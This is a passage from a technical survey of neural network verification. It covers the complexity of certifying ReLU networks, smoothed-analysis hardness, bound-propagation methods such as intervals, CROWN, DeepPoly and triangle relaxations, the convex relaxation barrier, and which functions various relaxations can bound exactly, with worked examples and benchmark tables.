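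Independent set is one of the hardest problems to approximate. It follows that for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant of every network with d inputs within a factor proportional to d^(1−c). A small variation proves the same for the ℓ₁ norm. (The paper also describes d as the network's encoding size. The proof does not support this reading, because graphs that are this hard have far more edges than nodes, and the network needs a weight for each edge.)

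Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but P ≠ NP is enough, because Zuckerman had already proved the bound for independent sets under that weaker assumption.

Froese and colleagues find that the Lipschitz constant of networks with two or more hidden layers is also hard to approximate within any constant factor. It is hard to decide whether a one-hidden-layer network's output is ever positive, and this problem can be reduced to approximating a Lipschitz constant by passing the output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so an approximation within any factor distinguishes the two cases.

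This argument needs a second hidden layer. With only one, approximation can be easier than exact computation. A special case of the one-hidden-layer problem is finding the longest vector in a zonotope, which is a sum of line segments. Froese and colleagues give a randomised approximation algorithm for this case that is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, although the exact problem is W[1]-hard for most of the usual norms.

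### Are hard networks fragile?

Some of the hard constructions in the literature break under tiny changes to their weights. The width-4 network, for example, depends on extremely steep slopes, and changing its weights by a billionth would break it. If all hard instances were like this, they would matter little in practice, because nobody sets weights that precisely.

Linear programming is an encouraging precedent. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for it, takes exponentially many steps on some specially built problems but is fast in practice. In 2004, Spielman and Teng explained this with smoothed analysis, which averages an algorithm's running time over small random noise added to each number in an instance. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if, for every original instance, this average is polynomial in the instance's size and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation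 of the noise. The simplex method has this property, so adding a little noise to a slow instance usually makes it fast to solve.

Soltanalian asks whether an exact verifier for ReLU networks could meet it too. In this model, an adversary chooses the network, and then each weight and bias q becomes q + σZ, where Z is an independent standard normal draw. The result is rounded to a fine grid, so it has finitely many digits, and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the output limit stay the same.

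The earlier 3SAT network does not provide a hard instance for this model. Its gap is 1/3 for every formula, but longer formulas need more weights, which increases the total effect of the noise and may push the maximum across the limit. A reduction that withstands a fixed amount of noise needs a gap that grows in proportion to the number of clauses m.

### A network that survives the noise

Such a gap requires formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, but an ordinary unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that breaks only one clause. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The fraction cannot exceed one eighth, because a random assignment breaks a clause with three different variables with probability 1/8. Håstad's theorem builds on the PCP theorem, the main source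 of hardness results for approximation.

Soltanalian translates each clause into four ReLUs. If p, q and s are the values of its three entries, each between 0 and 1, the clause contributes

(2/3)·[ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(q − 1/2) + ReLU(s − 1/2)] − ReLU((p + q + s)/3 − 1/3)

When all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause with j true entries gets j/3 from the first three units. If j is at least 1, the last unit subtracts (j − 1)/3. A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 and a false one contributes 0.

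Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot do better. Round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Before rounding, every entry costs the output a third of the distance it is about to move. A clause that is false after rounding can contribute at most a third of the total distance of its own three entries, which only pays back their cost, and a clause that is true after rounding never contributes more than 1/3. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum over the whole box is exactly

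(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum is m/3, or 20m/60. If every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses, the maximum is at most 18m/60. A limit of 19m/60 therefore leaves a margin of at least m/60 in both cases.

The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, while the original weights lie between −1 and 1. Changing one weight or bias changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, whatever the input. For a weight or bias in the hidden layer, the multiple is 2, because the inputs are at most 1 and clipping keeps the output weights between −2 and 2. Over the whole network, these multiples add up to at most 23m. The average size of Z is about 0.8, so the total possible shift averages at most about 0.8 × 23m/2048, or 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.0167m.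 This total is a sum of many independent contributions, so it is rarely far from its average, and the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the network has 4,001 hidden units, one of which serves only to make the rounding grid fine enough. The network's maximum output is 333.3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 300 otherwise, and the limit is 316.7. The noise can shift the output by about 9 on average, and the probability that it changes the answer is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

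This leaves the two cases far enough apart to allow approximation as well as noise. A verifier that estimated the noisy network's maximum to within 5, which is 1.5 per cent of 333, would still almost always distinguish them.

Soltanalian also measured how the tolerable noise depends on size, using copies of an eight-clause formula in which every assignment breaks exactly one clause. When every copy contained this contradiction, the noise level at which the proof's bound guaranteed the correct answer half the time barely changed, from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. When only one of the 128 copies contained it, that level fell to 0.0000085. The networks also tolerated more noise than the theorem guarantees. At a noise level of 0.042, about 86 times the theorem's value, networks made of 128 copies gave the correct answer 99 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single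 copy. At 0.063, the noise shifted the maxima systematically, and adding copies no longer pushed the success rate towards 100 per cent.

### From a noisy verifier to a fast algorithm for 3SAT

If some exact verifier had polynomial smoothed complexity, we could use it to decide whether one of Håstad's formulas is satisfiable. We would translate the formula into the network, add the noise, and run the verifier with a time limit of 100 times its expected running time, answering "satisfiable" if it reports a violating input. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e⁻⁸, because Soltanalian first copies the formula until it has at least 64 clauses. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1/100, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1/100 to the probability of failure.

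The total is far below the error allowed by BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating such an algorithm can make the error arbitrarily small. A verifier with polynomial smoothed complexity would therefore put all of NP inside BPP. Most theorists expect BPP to equal P, so they consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

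The argument requires the verifier to be fast on noisy versions of every network, including networks an adversary chooses before the noise is added. The theorem shows that hard instances do not depend on perfectly tuned weights. This result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, with or without noise, because training does not start from one of Håstad's formulas. Soltanalian notes that polynomial-time verification remains possible for networks with a fixed number of inputs, networks with few unstable neurons (ReLU units that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others), and trained networks with large safety margins.

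## How do fast certifiers bound a network, and how much precision do they lose?

An incomplete certifier replaces the set of values a network can reach with a larger set that is easier to optimise over. If the output stays within its limit on the larger set, it also does so on the real one, so the method is sound. If the output crosses the limit, the method returns "unknown", because the network may never produce the values that cross it. The fast methods differ mainly in how closely the larger set fits the real one.

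The network for "X and not X" is small enough to compare them by hand. For x between 0 and 1 it computes y = a + b − c − d, where

a = max(0, 1/2 − x), b = max(0, x − 1/2), c = max(0, 1 − 3x), d = max(0, 3x − 2)

The property is that y stays below 1/2, and the true maximum is 1/6.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method stores a lower and an upper bound for every unit and updates them layer by layer. Suppose each value hⱼ entering a layer lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, and a unit computes the weighted sum z = β + Σ wⱼhⱼ. Write wⱼ⁺ for max(wⱼ, 0) and wⱼ⁻ for min(wⱼ, 0). Then z lies between

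L = β + Σ (wⱼ⁺lⱼ + wⱼ⁻uⱼ) and U = β + Σ (wⱼ⁺uⱼ + wⱼ⁻lⱼ)

To compute the upper bound U on a unit's value before the ReLU, the certifier uses each input's largest value where the weight is positive and its smallest value where the weight is negative. For the lower bound L, it does the opposite. Since the ReLU never decreases, the unit's output lies between max(0, L) and max(0, U). These intervals are the inputs to the next layer. The computation takes about as long as running the network twice.

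In the example, the weighted sums of a and b lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so both units lie between 0 and 1/2. The weighted sums of c and d lie between −2 and 1, so these units lie between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the output is

y ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1

which is six times the true maximum. The method has forgotten that a reaches 1/2 only at x = 0 and b only at x = 1. In a deep network this happens again at every layer, and each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

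### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the connection between a unit's weighted sum z and its output h. If z is never negative on the region, then h = z, and if z is never positive, then h = 0. Only unstable neurons, with L < 0 < U, need an approximation. In 2017 Ehlers proposed three inequalities for them:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

The third inequality keeps the ReLU's output on or below the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). Together the inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between L and U. Combining them with the equations for the weighted sums and the inequalities for the input region gives a linear program, whose maximum is an upper bound on the network's output.

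The third inequality gives a ≤ (1 − x)/2 and b ≤ x/2, so y ≤ 1/2 − c − d. In the earlier proof, these same bounds narrowly failed without a split. They allow y = 1/2 with c = d = 0, so the linear program's maximum is exactly 1/2.

A triangle's area is |L|U/2, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the neuron's relaxation error. In the example, the areas are 1/8 for a and b and 1 for c and d. Splitting the problem at x = 1/2 removes most of this error. In the left half, a is always active and b and d are always zero, so their triangles disappear. The weighted sum of c now lies between −1/2 and 1, which shrinks its triangle from 1 to 1/4. The output is y = 1/2 − x − c, and the constraints c ≥ 0 and c ≥ 1 − 3x limit y to at most 1/6, the true maximum, as in the earlier proof tree. The right half is a mirror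 image.

### CROWN, DeepPoly and back-substitution

Linear programs of this kind become slow for large networks, partly because the triangles require values of L and U for every neuron, and computing the tightest values takes two more linear programs per neuron. CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoid linear programming by keeping only one line below the ReLU and one above it. The upper line is the same as in the triangle, and the lower bound is h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

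With one line on each side, the certifier can work backwards from the output. It replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each unit that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. This gives a linear bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeating the step eventually gives a linear bound A·x + β in terms of the input. On a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the maximum of that bound is

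A·x₀ + β + ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|)

The certifier runs one such pass per layer to find that layer's L and U, so the number of steps grows with the square of the depth.

The result depends on the choice of α. In the example, using the same α for c and d gives

y ≤ 1/2 − α(1 − 3x) − α(3x − 2) = 1/2 + α

Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so here α = 1/3 and the bound is 5/6. To keep the area between the two lines small, DeepPoly and the adaptive version of CROWN set α = 0 if |L| is at least U and α = 1 otherwise. Here they use α = 0, and the bound is 1/2, the same as the full triangle gives.

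The ranking changes after the split. In the left half the bound is

y ≤ 1/2 − x − α(1 − 3x)

The weighted sum of c now reaches further above zero than below it, so the area rule gives α = 1. The bound becomes 2x − 1/2, which is 1/2 at x = 1/2, and the proof fails again. Fast-Lin uses α = 2/3, which gives the bound x − 1/6, with a maximum of 1/3. The best choice is α = 1/3, because the terms in x then cancel and leave a bound of 1/6. The multiplier on the constraint 1 − 3x ≤ c in the earlier proof tree is also 1/3.

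Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a certifier can search for a good value and stop at any time. α-CROWN (Xu and colleagues, 2021) searches with gradient steps, which are also used to train networks.

| Method | Bound for x from 0 to 1 | Bound after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fast-Lin | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| DeepPoly, adaptive CROWN | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| α-CROWN with the best slopes | 1/2 | 1/6 |
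| Triangle linear program | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| True maximum | 1/6 | 1/6 |

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many such methods. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how close better lines and slopes could bring the bounds to the true values. They first showed that the methods fit one framework, in which a certifier replaces each activation function separately with a convex set. For ReLU networks, the best possible method in this framework is the triangle linear program with the tightest L and U for every unit. Some certifiers instead work on the dual problem, choosing multipliers for the constraints, but Salman and colleagues proved that these have the same limit.

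They then computed this limit for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For a network with 10,000 neurons, this means solving roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. The experiments involved about 100 million linear programs and used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows some results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each figure bounds the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some allowed change to the pixels. An attack gives a lower bound because it finds actual failures, while a certifier gives an upper bound because it counts every image it cannot certify as an error. The exact solver had an hour per image, and a range means it ran out of time on some images. The greedy method is a fast dual algorithm by Wong and Kolter.

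| Training | Largest pixel change | Attack | Exact solver | Optimal relaxation | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To improve the certified bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the optimal relaxation gives an error bound about 10 percentage points lower than the greedy method's. That bound is still 46 points above the error the attack found. The attack may have missed some failures, but the exact solver proved that the error is at most 34.4 per cent, so at least 27 of the 46 points come from the relaxation.

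Salman and colleagues also compared the radius that the optimal relaxation could certify with the smallest change an attack needed, using ten images per network. On MNIST, the attack needed a change 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius for networks trained ordinarily or on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the two average distances differed by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4.

The "barrier" in the title therefore combines a theorem with a measurement. The theorem says that no method in the framework beats the triangle linear program. That this program is far from the truth is an empirical finding about the networks they tested. It is much closer for networks whose training rewarded a good certified bound. Loose bounds can be useful in such training too, as Salman and colleagues point out: Gowal and colleagues had obtained some of the best certified accuracy of the time by training with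 plain intervals. (A separate line of theory asks which functions have a network that a given relaxation can bound exactly.)

### Relaxing the whole neuron

The triangle relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only the weighted sum z, not the individual inputs that produced it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the smallest convex set that contains all the neuron's possible inputs together with the outputs they produce.

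The maximum network from the first section shows the difference. On the unit square its output is y = u + x₂, with u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The weighted sum of u lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives

u ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

and y can be as large as 3/2, at the corner (1, 1). The tighter relaxation has two upper bounds instead:

u ≤ x₁ and u ≤ 1 − x₂

Both inequalities hold everywhere on the square, and their average is the triangle's bound. At (1, 1) they force u to be zero, while the triangle allows 1/2. Adding x₂ to both sides of the second inequality gives y ≤ 1, the true maximum, without a case split. The running example's bounds would not get tighter, because its units have only one input, which makes the two relaxations identical.

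The disadvantage is the number of inequalities. A neuron with two inputs needs at most two upper bounds, but one with ten inputs can need 1,260, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a program doesn't have to list them all. Given a candidate solution, it can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs, add it, and solve again. At least in theory, this lets the program solve the full relaxation in polynomial time.

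Two certifiers, FastC2V and OptC2V, use this idea. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and replaces upper lines with violated inequalities, while OptC2V adds the inequalities to the triangle linear program. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each method certified for two networks, one with six layers of 100 units and one with nine layers of 200. The last row gives the number of correctly classified images for which an attack found no violating input.

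| Method | 6 × 100: images | Seconds per image | 9 × 200: images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57 |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 51 | 307 | 2,825 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 137 | 528 | 3,451 |
| No attack found | 842 | | 911 | |

FastC2V beat the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks in the study and was faster on all seven, so the barrier does not limit all fast methods. But OptC2V took almost an hour per image on the larger network and still left 383 images undecided.

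Much of that time went into general-purpose linear programming software. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) wrote GPU-based dual solvers for an equivalent relaxation. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so these solvers can stop early. One of them, Active Set, keeps multipliers for only a few of the inequalities and adds more as it runs, so its memory use grows. Another, Saddle Point, uses memory in proportion to the size of the network but improves more slowly at first. On a CIFAR-10 network, Active Set produced better bounds on average than a commercial solver with one extra inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. The tighter bounds still take longer to compute than the triangle's, so De Palma and colleagues use them inside a complete verifier only where they expect fewer case splits to make up for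 the extra time.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A certifier can also bound several neurons jointly. In the running example, two such bounds are

a − c ≤ (1 − x)/4 and b − d ≤ x/4

Each side of these inequalities consists of straight pieces, so checking the points where the pieces meet is enough to confirm them. The first holds with equality at x = 1/3 and x = 1, and the second at x = 0 and x = 2/3. Adding them gives y ≤ 1/4, which proves the property without a split. The choice of neurons matters, though, because relaxing a and b together leaves the bound at 1/2. The sum a + b equals 1/2 at both x = 0 and x = 1, and a convex set that contains both points also contains the point halfway between them.

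Computing joint bounds for every group of neurons would take too long. Shmuel and Katz compute them for a small selection in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), using the same rules to choose the selection that verifiers use to decide where to split. On MNIST robustness queries, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49 per cent more and reduced its running time by 17 per cent.

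Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxed set without removing any real behaviour of the network. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took them from mixed-integer programming software, which may find none before the time limit when the network is large. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive them from cases that the verifier has already settled. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs where units 1 and 3 are both inactive. A violating input must then activate at least one of them, which gives the inequality

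s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

where s is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The inequality can tighten the bounds in other cases too, including ones where the verifier has not split on either unit. For CIFAR-100 networks with millions of parameters, the software's cuts did not increase the number of certified instances from 119. The new cuts raised it to 125, out of 168 for which no attack had succeeded.

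### The gap in 2026

All these methods work best when every pixel can change independently, so that the input region is a box. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the region is a ball, and most certifiers enclose the values it produces at the first layer in a box. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for an image with 784 pixels. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting loss of precision geometric loss and distinguishes it from functional loss, which arises when the linear bounds are not the best ones for the chosen set.

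Their method keeps the exact shape of the ball after the first layer's weights stretch and rotate it. On one CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, α-CROWN certified 0.5 per cent of the test images, taking about 2.5 seconds each. An earlier method that used ellipsoids certified 9 per cent, and their method certified 39.5 per cent, taking about 25 seconds each. Adding case splits raised this to 49 per cent. Attacks failed on 63.5 per cent of the images, so no method could certify more than that.

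### Loss of precision and worst-case hardness

Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time certifier fails on some safe networks, whichever convex sets it uses. If such a certifier could prove every true property, it would answer "unknown" only when the property was false, so it would solve certification, a coNP-complete problem, in polynomial time.

This argument doesn't identify those networks, and many failures have nothing to do with it. The triangle relaxation fails on "X and not X", which is obviously unsatisfiable and whose network has only four units. It fails on every unsatisfiable formula in the one-hidden-layer construction, however easy the formula is to refute. The upper lines of the two units for each variable always add up to 1/2, and at the centre of the box the entries of each clause add up to 3/2, so no clause subtracts anything. The relaxed maximum is therefore n/2 whether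 or not the formula is satisfiable.

Salman and colleagues found similar cases in their experiments. For the network trained to achieve a good certified bound, the exact solver determined whether each image was robust within its time limit. The optimal relaxation failed to certify nearly 3 per cent of the images, although the solver had proved them robust.

The approximation results imply that every fast certifier is wrong by an enormous factor on some networks, but neither they nor the theorem determines the error on a particular trained network, which depends heavily on training. In the table of robust errors, two networks have the same layout and face the same pixel changes of up to 0.1. The optimal relaxation's bound is 46 percentage points above the error found by the attack for one network and less than 4 points above it for the other.

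## For which networks can a convex relaxation be exact?

Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one and loose for another. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs zero for every x. For x between −1 and 1, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 1 on its output, and the triangle relaxation gives 1/2. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, and both methods bound it exactly. A loose bound may therefore result from the choice of network rather than the function, which raises the question of whether every function has some network that a given relaxation bounds exactly.

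The answer depends on what "exact" means. The strict definition requires the computed minimum and maximum to be correct on every box of inputs, while the weaker one requires this only on one fixed region.

### Interval analysis and three points

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) show in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that interval analysis fails on a data set of three points on a line, labelled negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. A network classifies an input by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier gives the correct sign for every input less than 1 away from a data point. Some networks with one hidden layer do this, but interval analysis cannot prove it for any ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout.

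The output of a perfect classifier changes from negative to positive at −1 and back to negative at 1, so it is zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, then interval analysis of some smaller interval strictly between them gives a range that contains this output, which here is zero. The smaller interval lies inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive on [−ε, ε].

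The loss of precision comes from addition. ReLUs and multiplications by a constant never turn a steadily rising or falling quantity into one that does both, so a network can return to an earlier value only by adding a rising quantity to a falling one. Interval analysis then adds up extremes that occur at different inputs. For example, the network

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x|, which classifies the three points perfectly. Its true minimum on [−ε, ε] is 1 − ε, but the interval bound is 1 − 2ε, so the proof fails from ε = 1/2 onwards.

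A deeper network does much better. Let

S_a(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − a + 0.1))

The function Sₐ(x) is 0 up to a − 0.1, rises linearly to 1 at a + 0.1, and stays there. For the network −1 + 2S₋₁(x) − 2S₁(x), interval analysis proves the right sign at every distance below 0.95 from each point. Steeper ramps bring this limit closer to 1. The theorem rules out a single network for which interval analysis succeeds at every distance below 1, but it allows a different network for each distance.

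A stronger limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each. With nine or more points, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust within a distance of 1/2 of every point. For a distance of 0.1, the threshold is 25 points. Each time the output changes direction, the network needs more ReLU slope to cancel the slope already there. A unit that has switched on stays on for all points further along, so the interval widths add up even though the slopes cancel in the output.

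### Functions of one variable

The theorem about repeated outputs also implies that interval analysis is inexact for every network that computes |x|. Since |−1| = |1| = 1, there is some interval strictly between −1 and 1 for which interval analysis computes a range containing 1, although |x| is below 1 there. The triangle relaxation avoids this problem. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], its upper bounds on the two terms are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum.

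Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, worked out which functions each common relaxation can handle, using the strict definition of exactness. They consider the continuous piecewise linear functions that ReLU networks compute. With one input, their results are:

- For interval analysis, every function that only rises or only falls has an exact network, but some convex functions, such as |x|, have none.
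- For DeepPoly with a fixed lower line and for the triangle relaxation, every rising or falling function and every convex function has an exact network. Whether all other functions have one was still open.
- For relaxations that bound all units of a layer jointly, every function has an exact network, and one hidden layer is enough.

The first result uses ramps like S_a. Interval analysis is exact for each ramp, and a rising function is a constant plus a sum of ramps. All the ramps reach their largest values at the right end of the interval, so adding their separate maxima to the constant gives the function's exact maximum.

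A convex function is the sum of a linear function and positive multiples of ReLUs, each of which bends the graph upwards at one point. The triangle relaxation is exact for such a sum because every unit's upper line touches the unit's graph at both ends of the interval, where a convex function has its maximum. Each unit can be active to the left or the right of its bend, so a function with ten bends has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 exact networks of this form. If DeepPoly always uses zero as its lower line, only one network of a similar form is exact. Baader and colleagues suggest that the triangle relaxation's larger choice of exact networks could help when training networks for certification, if the harder optimisation problem can be overcome.

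### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation is inexact even for max(x₁, x₂), which is convex and increasing. An earlier section showed that for the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes this function, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2 on the unit square, where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that the relaxation is inexact for every other ReLU network that computes the function. Every looser relaxation, such as intervals or DeepPoly, is therefore inexact as well.

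The proof by Baader and colleagues reduces every candidate network for the maximum function to x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is a small square in which every unit either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside that square, the switching units all depend on z = x₁ − x₂. A sum of ReLUs of multiples of z simplifies to γz + α·ReLU(z) for some γ and α, and so does a ReLU applied to such a sum. Baader and colleagues show that these replacements never loosen the triangle bounds. The replacements leave only a linear term and one ReLU, and because the network computes the maximum, the result must be x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation is inexact for this network, so it was also inexact for the original.

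On a square of side s across the diagonal, the simplified network's bound is too high by s/2. Because the square may be tiny, the argument proves that some error is unavoidable, but not that the error is large on the regions people want to certify.

Computational hardness does not cause the failure either, because the largest value of max(x₁, x₂) on a box is the larger of the two upper limits.

### Relaxing whole layers at once

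Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ask whether relaxing many neurons jointly removes the barrier. Ignoring how much computation this takes, they study the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing a given set) of each layer's input-output pairs over the inputs it receives.

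Even this relaxation fails on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer has two units:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The output is

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. If both first-layer units are active, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so y = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. If one of them is zero, its own term already contributes 1. The true minimum is therefore 1, and the input (−1, 0) reaches it with u₁ = u₂ = 1/2.

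The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set containing both also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where y = 0. The network never produces (1, 1), but the relaxation must include it, so its lower bound on y is at most 0 and it cannot prove the true property that y stays above 1/2.

Better constraints on the next layer do not help, because they must be sound for every point in the convex set of possible values for u₁ and u₂ that the relaxation passes on. That set contains (1, 1), so the constraints can restrict what the network computes from (1, 1) but cannot exclude the point.

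Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 while the relaxation still allows 0, so scaling the weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Rescaling also widens the network's true output range, so the error does not grow relative to that range. But Mao and colleagues prove that the relative error is unbounded too. They build a network whose output barely changes on the values the first layer can reach but varies widely elsewhere in their convex hull. The range computed by the relaxation can then be arbitrarily many times as wide as the true one.

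### Relaxing several layers together

A relaxation can also cover several consecutive layers jointly. If it covers all of them, its bounds are exact by definition, because it computes the convex hull of the network's input-output pairs. Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation covering only a fixed number of consecutive layers, or a fixed fraction of them such as 90 per cent, gives inexact bounds on some network.

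The proof inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged. The example above has five layers if weighted sums and ReLUs count separately. Adding 55 identity layers after u₁ and u₂ makes 60, so a group with 90 per cent of the layers has 54. No 54 consecutive layers include both a layer that helps produce u₁ and u₂ and a layer that helps compute y from them, so the relaxation must again allow (1, 1).

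A verifier could delete identity layers before it starts, so this padded network would not be a serious obstacle in practice. The theorem concerns relaxations that are applied to the network without changing it first. It does not depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### Two ways to make the bounds exact

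One remedy is to add ReLU units that leave the function unchanged on the region. In the example, y ranges from 1 to 2. Mao and colleagues append a clip, which in this case is

z = 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2)

When y is between 1 and 2, z equals y. The difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and 1 for every y. These bounds are linear inequalities, so they also hold throughout the convex hull, and the joint relaxation gives exactly 1 ≤ z ≤ 2 however loose its bounds on y were. In general, two extra ReLUs per output are enough.

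Mao and colleagues describe this as impossible for relaxations that treat each neuron separately, citing the theorem about the maximum function. But that theorem requires exactness on every box, while the clip is exact only on the region it was built for. On one fixed region, even interval analysis can be exact if one ReLU goes inside the other:

z = 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 1))

The inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one lies between 0 and 1, and z lies between 1 and 2.

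The two kinds of relaxation differ on the maximum function. The joint relaxation is exact on every box for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is the maximum of two numbers, and for the maximum of d numbers if the network compares them one at a time. The triangle relaxation is not exact for any network that computes these functions.

The other remedy is to split the input region. In the two-input example, splitting at x₂ = 0 raises the lower bound from 0 to 2/3, which proves that y stays above 1/2. Splitting on whether each first-layer unit is active gives four cases and the exact minimum of 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation is exact on any piece of the region whose image remains convex after every layer, and that the input region can always be split into finitely many such pieces.

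Mao and colleagues also compare how many cases a branch-and-bound search needs with each relaxation. For the maximum of 11 numbers between 0 and 1, a search with the joint relaxation needs one case, while a search with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This assumes the single-neuron search keeps splitting until no unit can switch. Practical verifiers stop as soon as a bound proves the property, so they may need fewer cases. Mao and colleagues leave designing a practical algorithm to future work.

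### Networks with almost exact interval bounds

The impossibility results concern exact bounds. If a small error is acceptable, even interval analysis is enough. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every error δ > 0, some network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved this for ReLU networks in 2020, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to most activation functions in use.

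The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/3. Each slice has a subnetwork whose output is close to 1 where f lies above the slice and close to 0 where f lies below it. The sum of these outputs, multiplied by δ/3, approximates f. Suppose f ranges from 2 to 5 on some box. In interval analysis, the slices below 2 contribute their full height, those above 5 contribute almost nothing, and each slice in between contributes between zero and its full height. The total therefore ranges from about 2 to about 5, which matches the range of f.

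To check whether a whole box lies above a slice, the subnetwork uses detectors for boxes of every size on a fine grid. A grid with ten cells per input has 55 boxes for one input, about 503 million for five inputs and roughly 10¹³⁶⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small image. The theorem therefore proves that suitable networks exist, but its construction is far too large to use for images.

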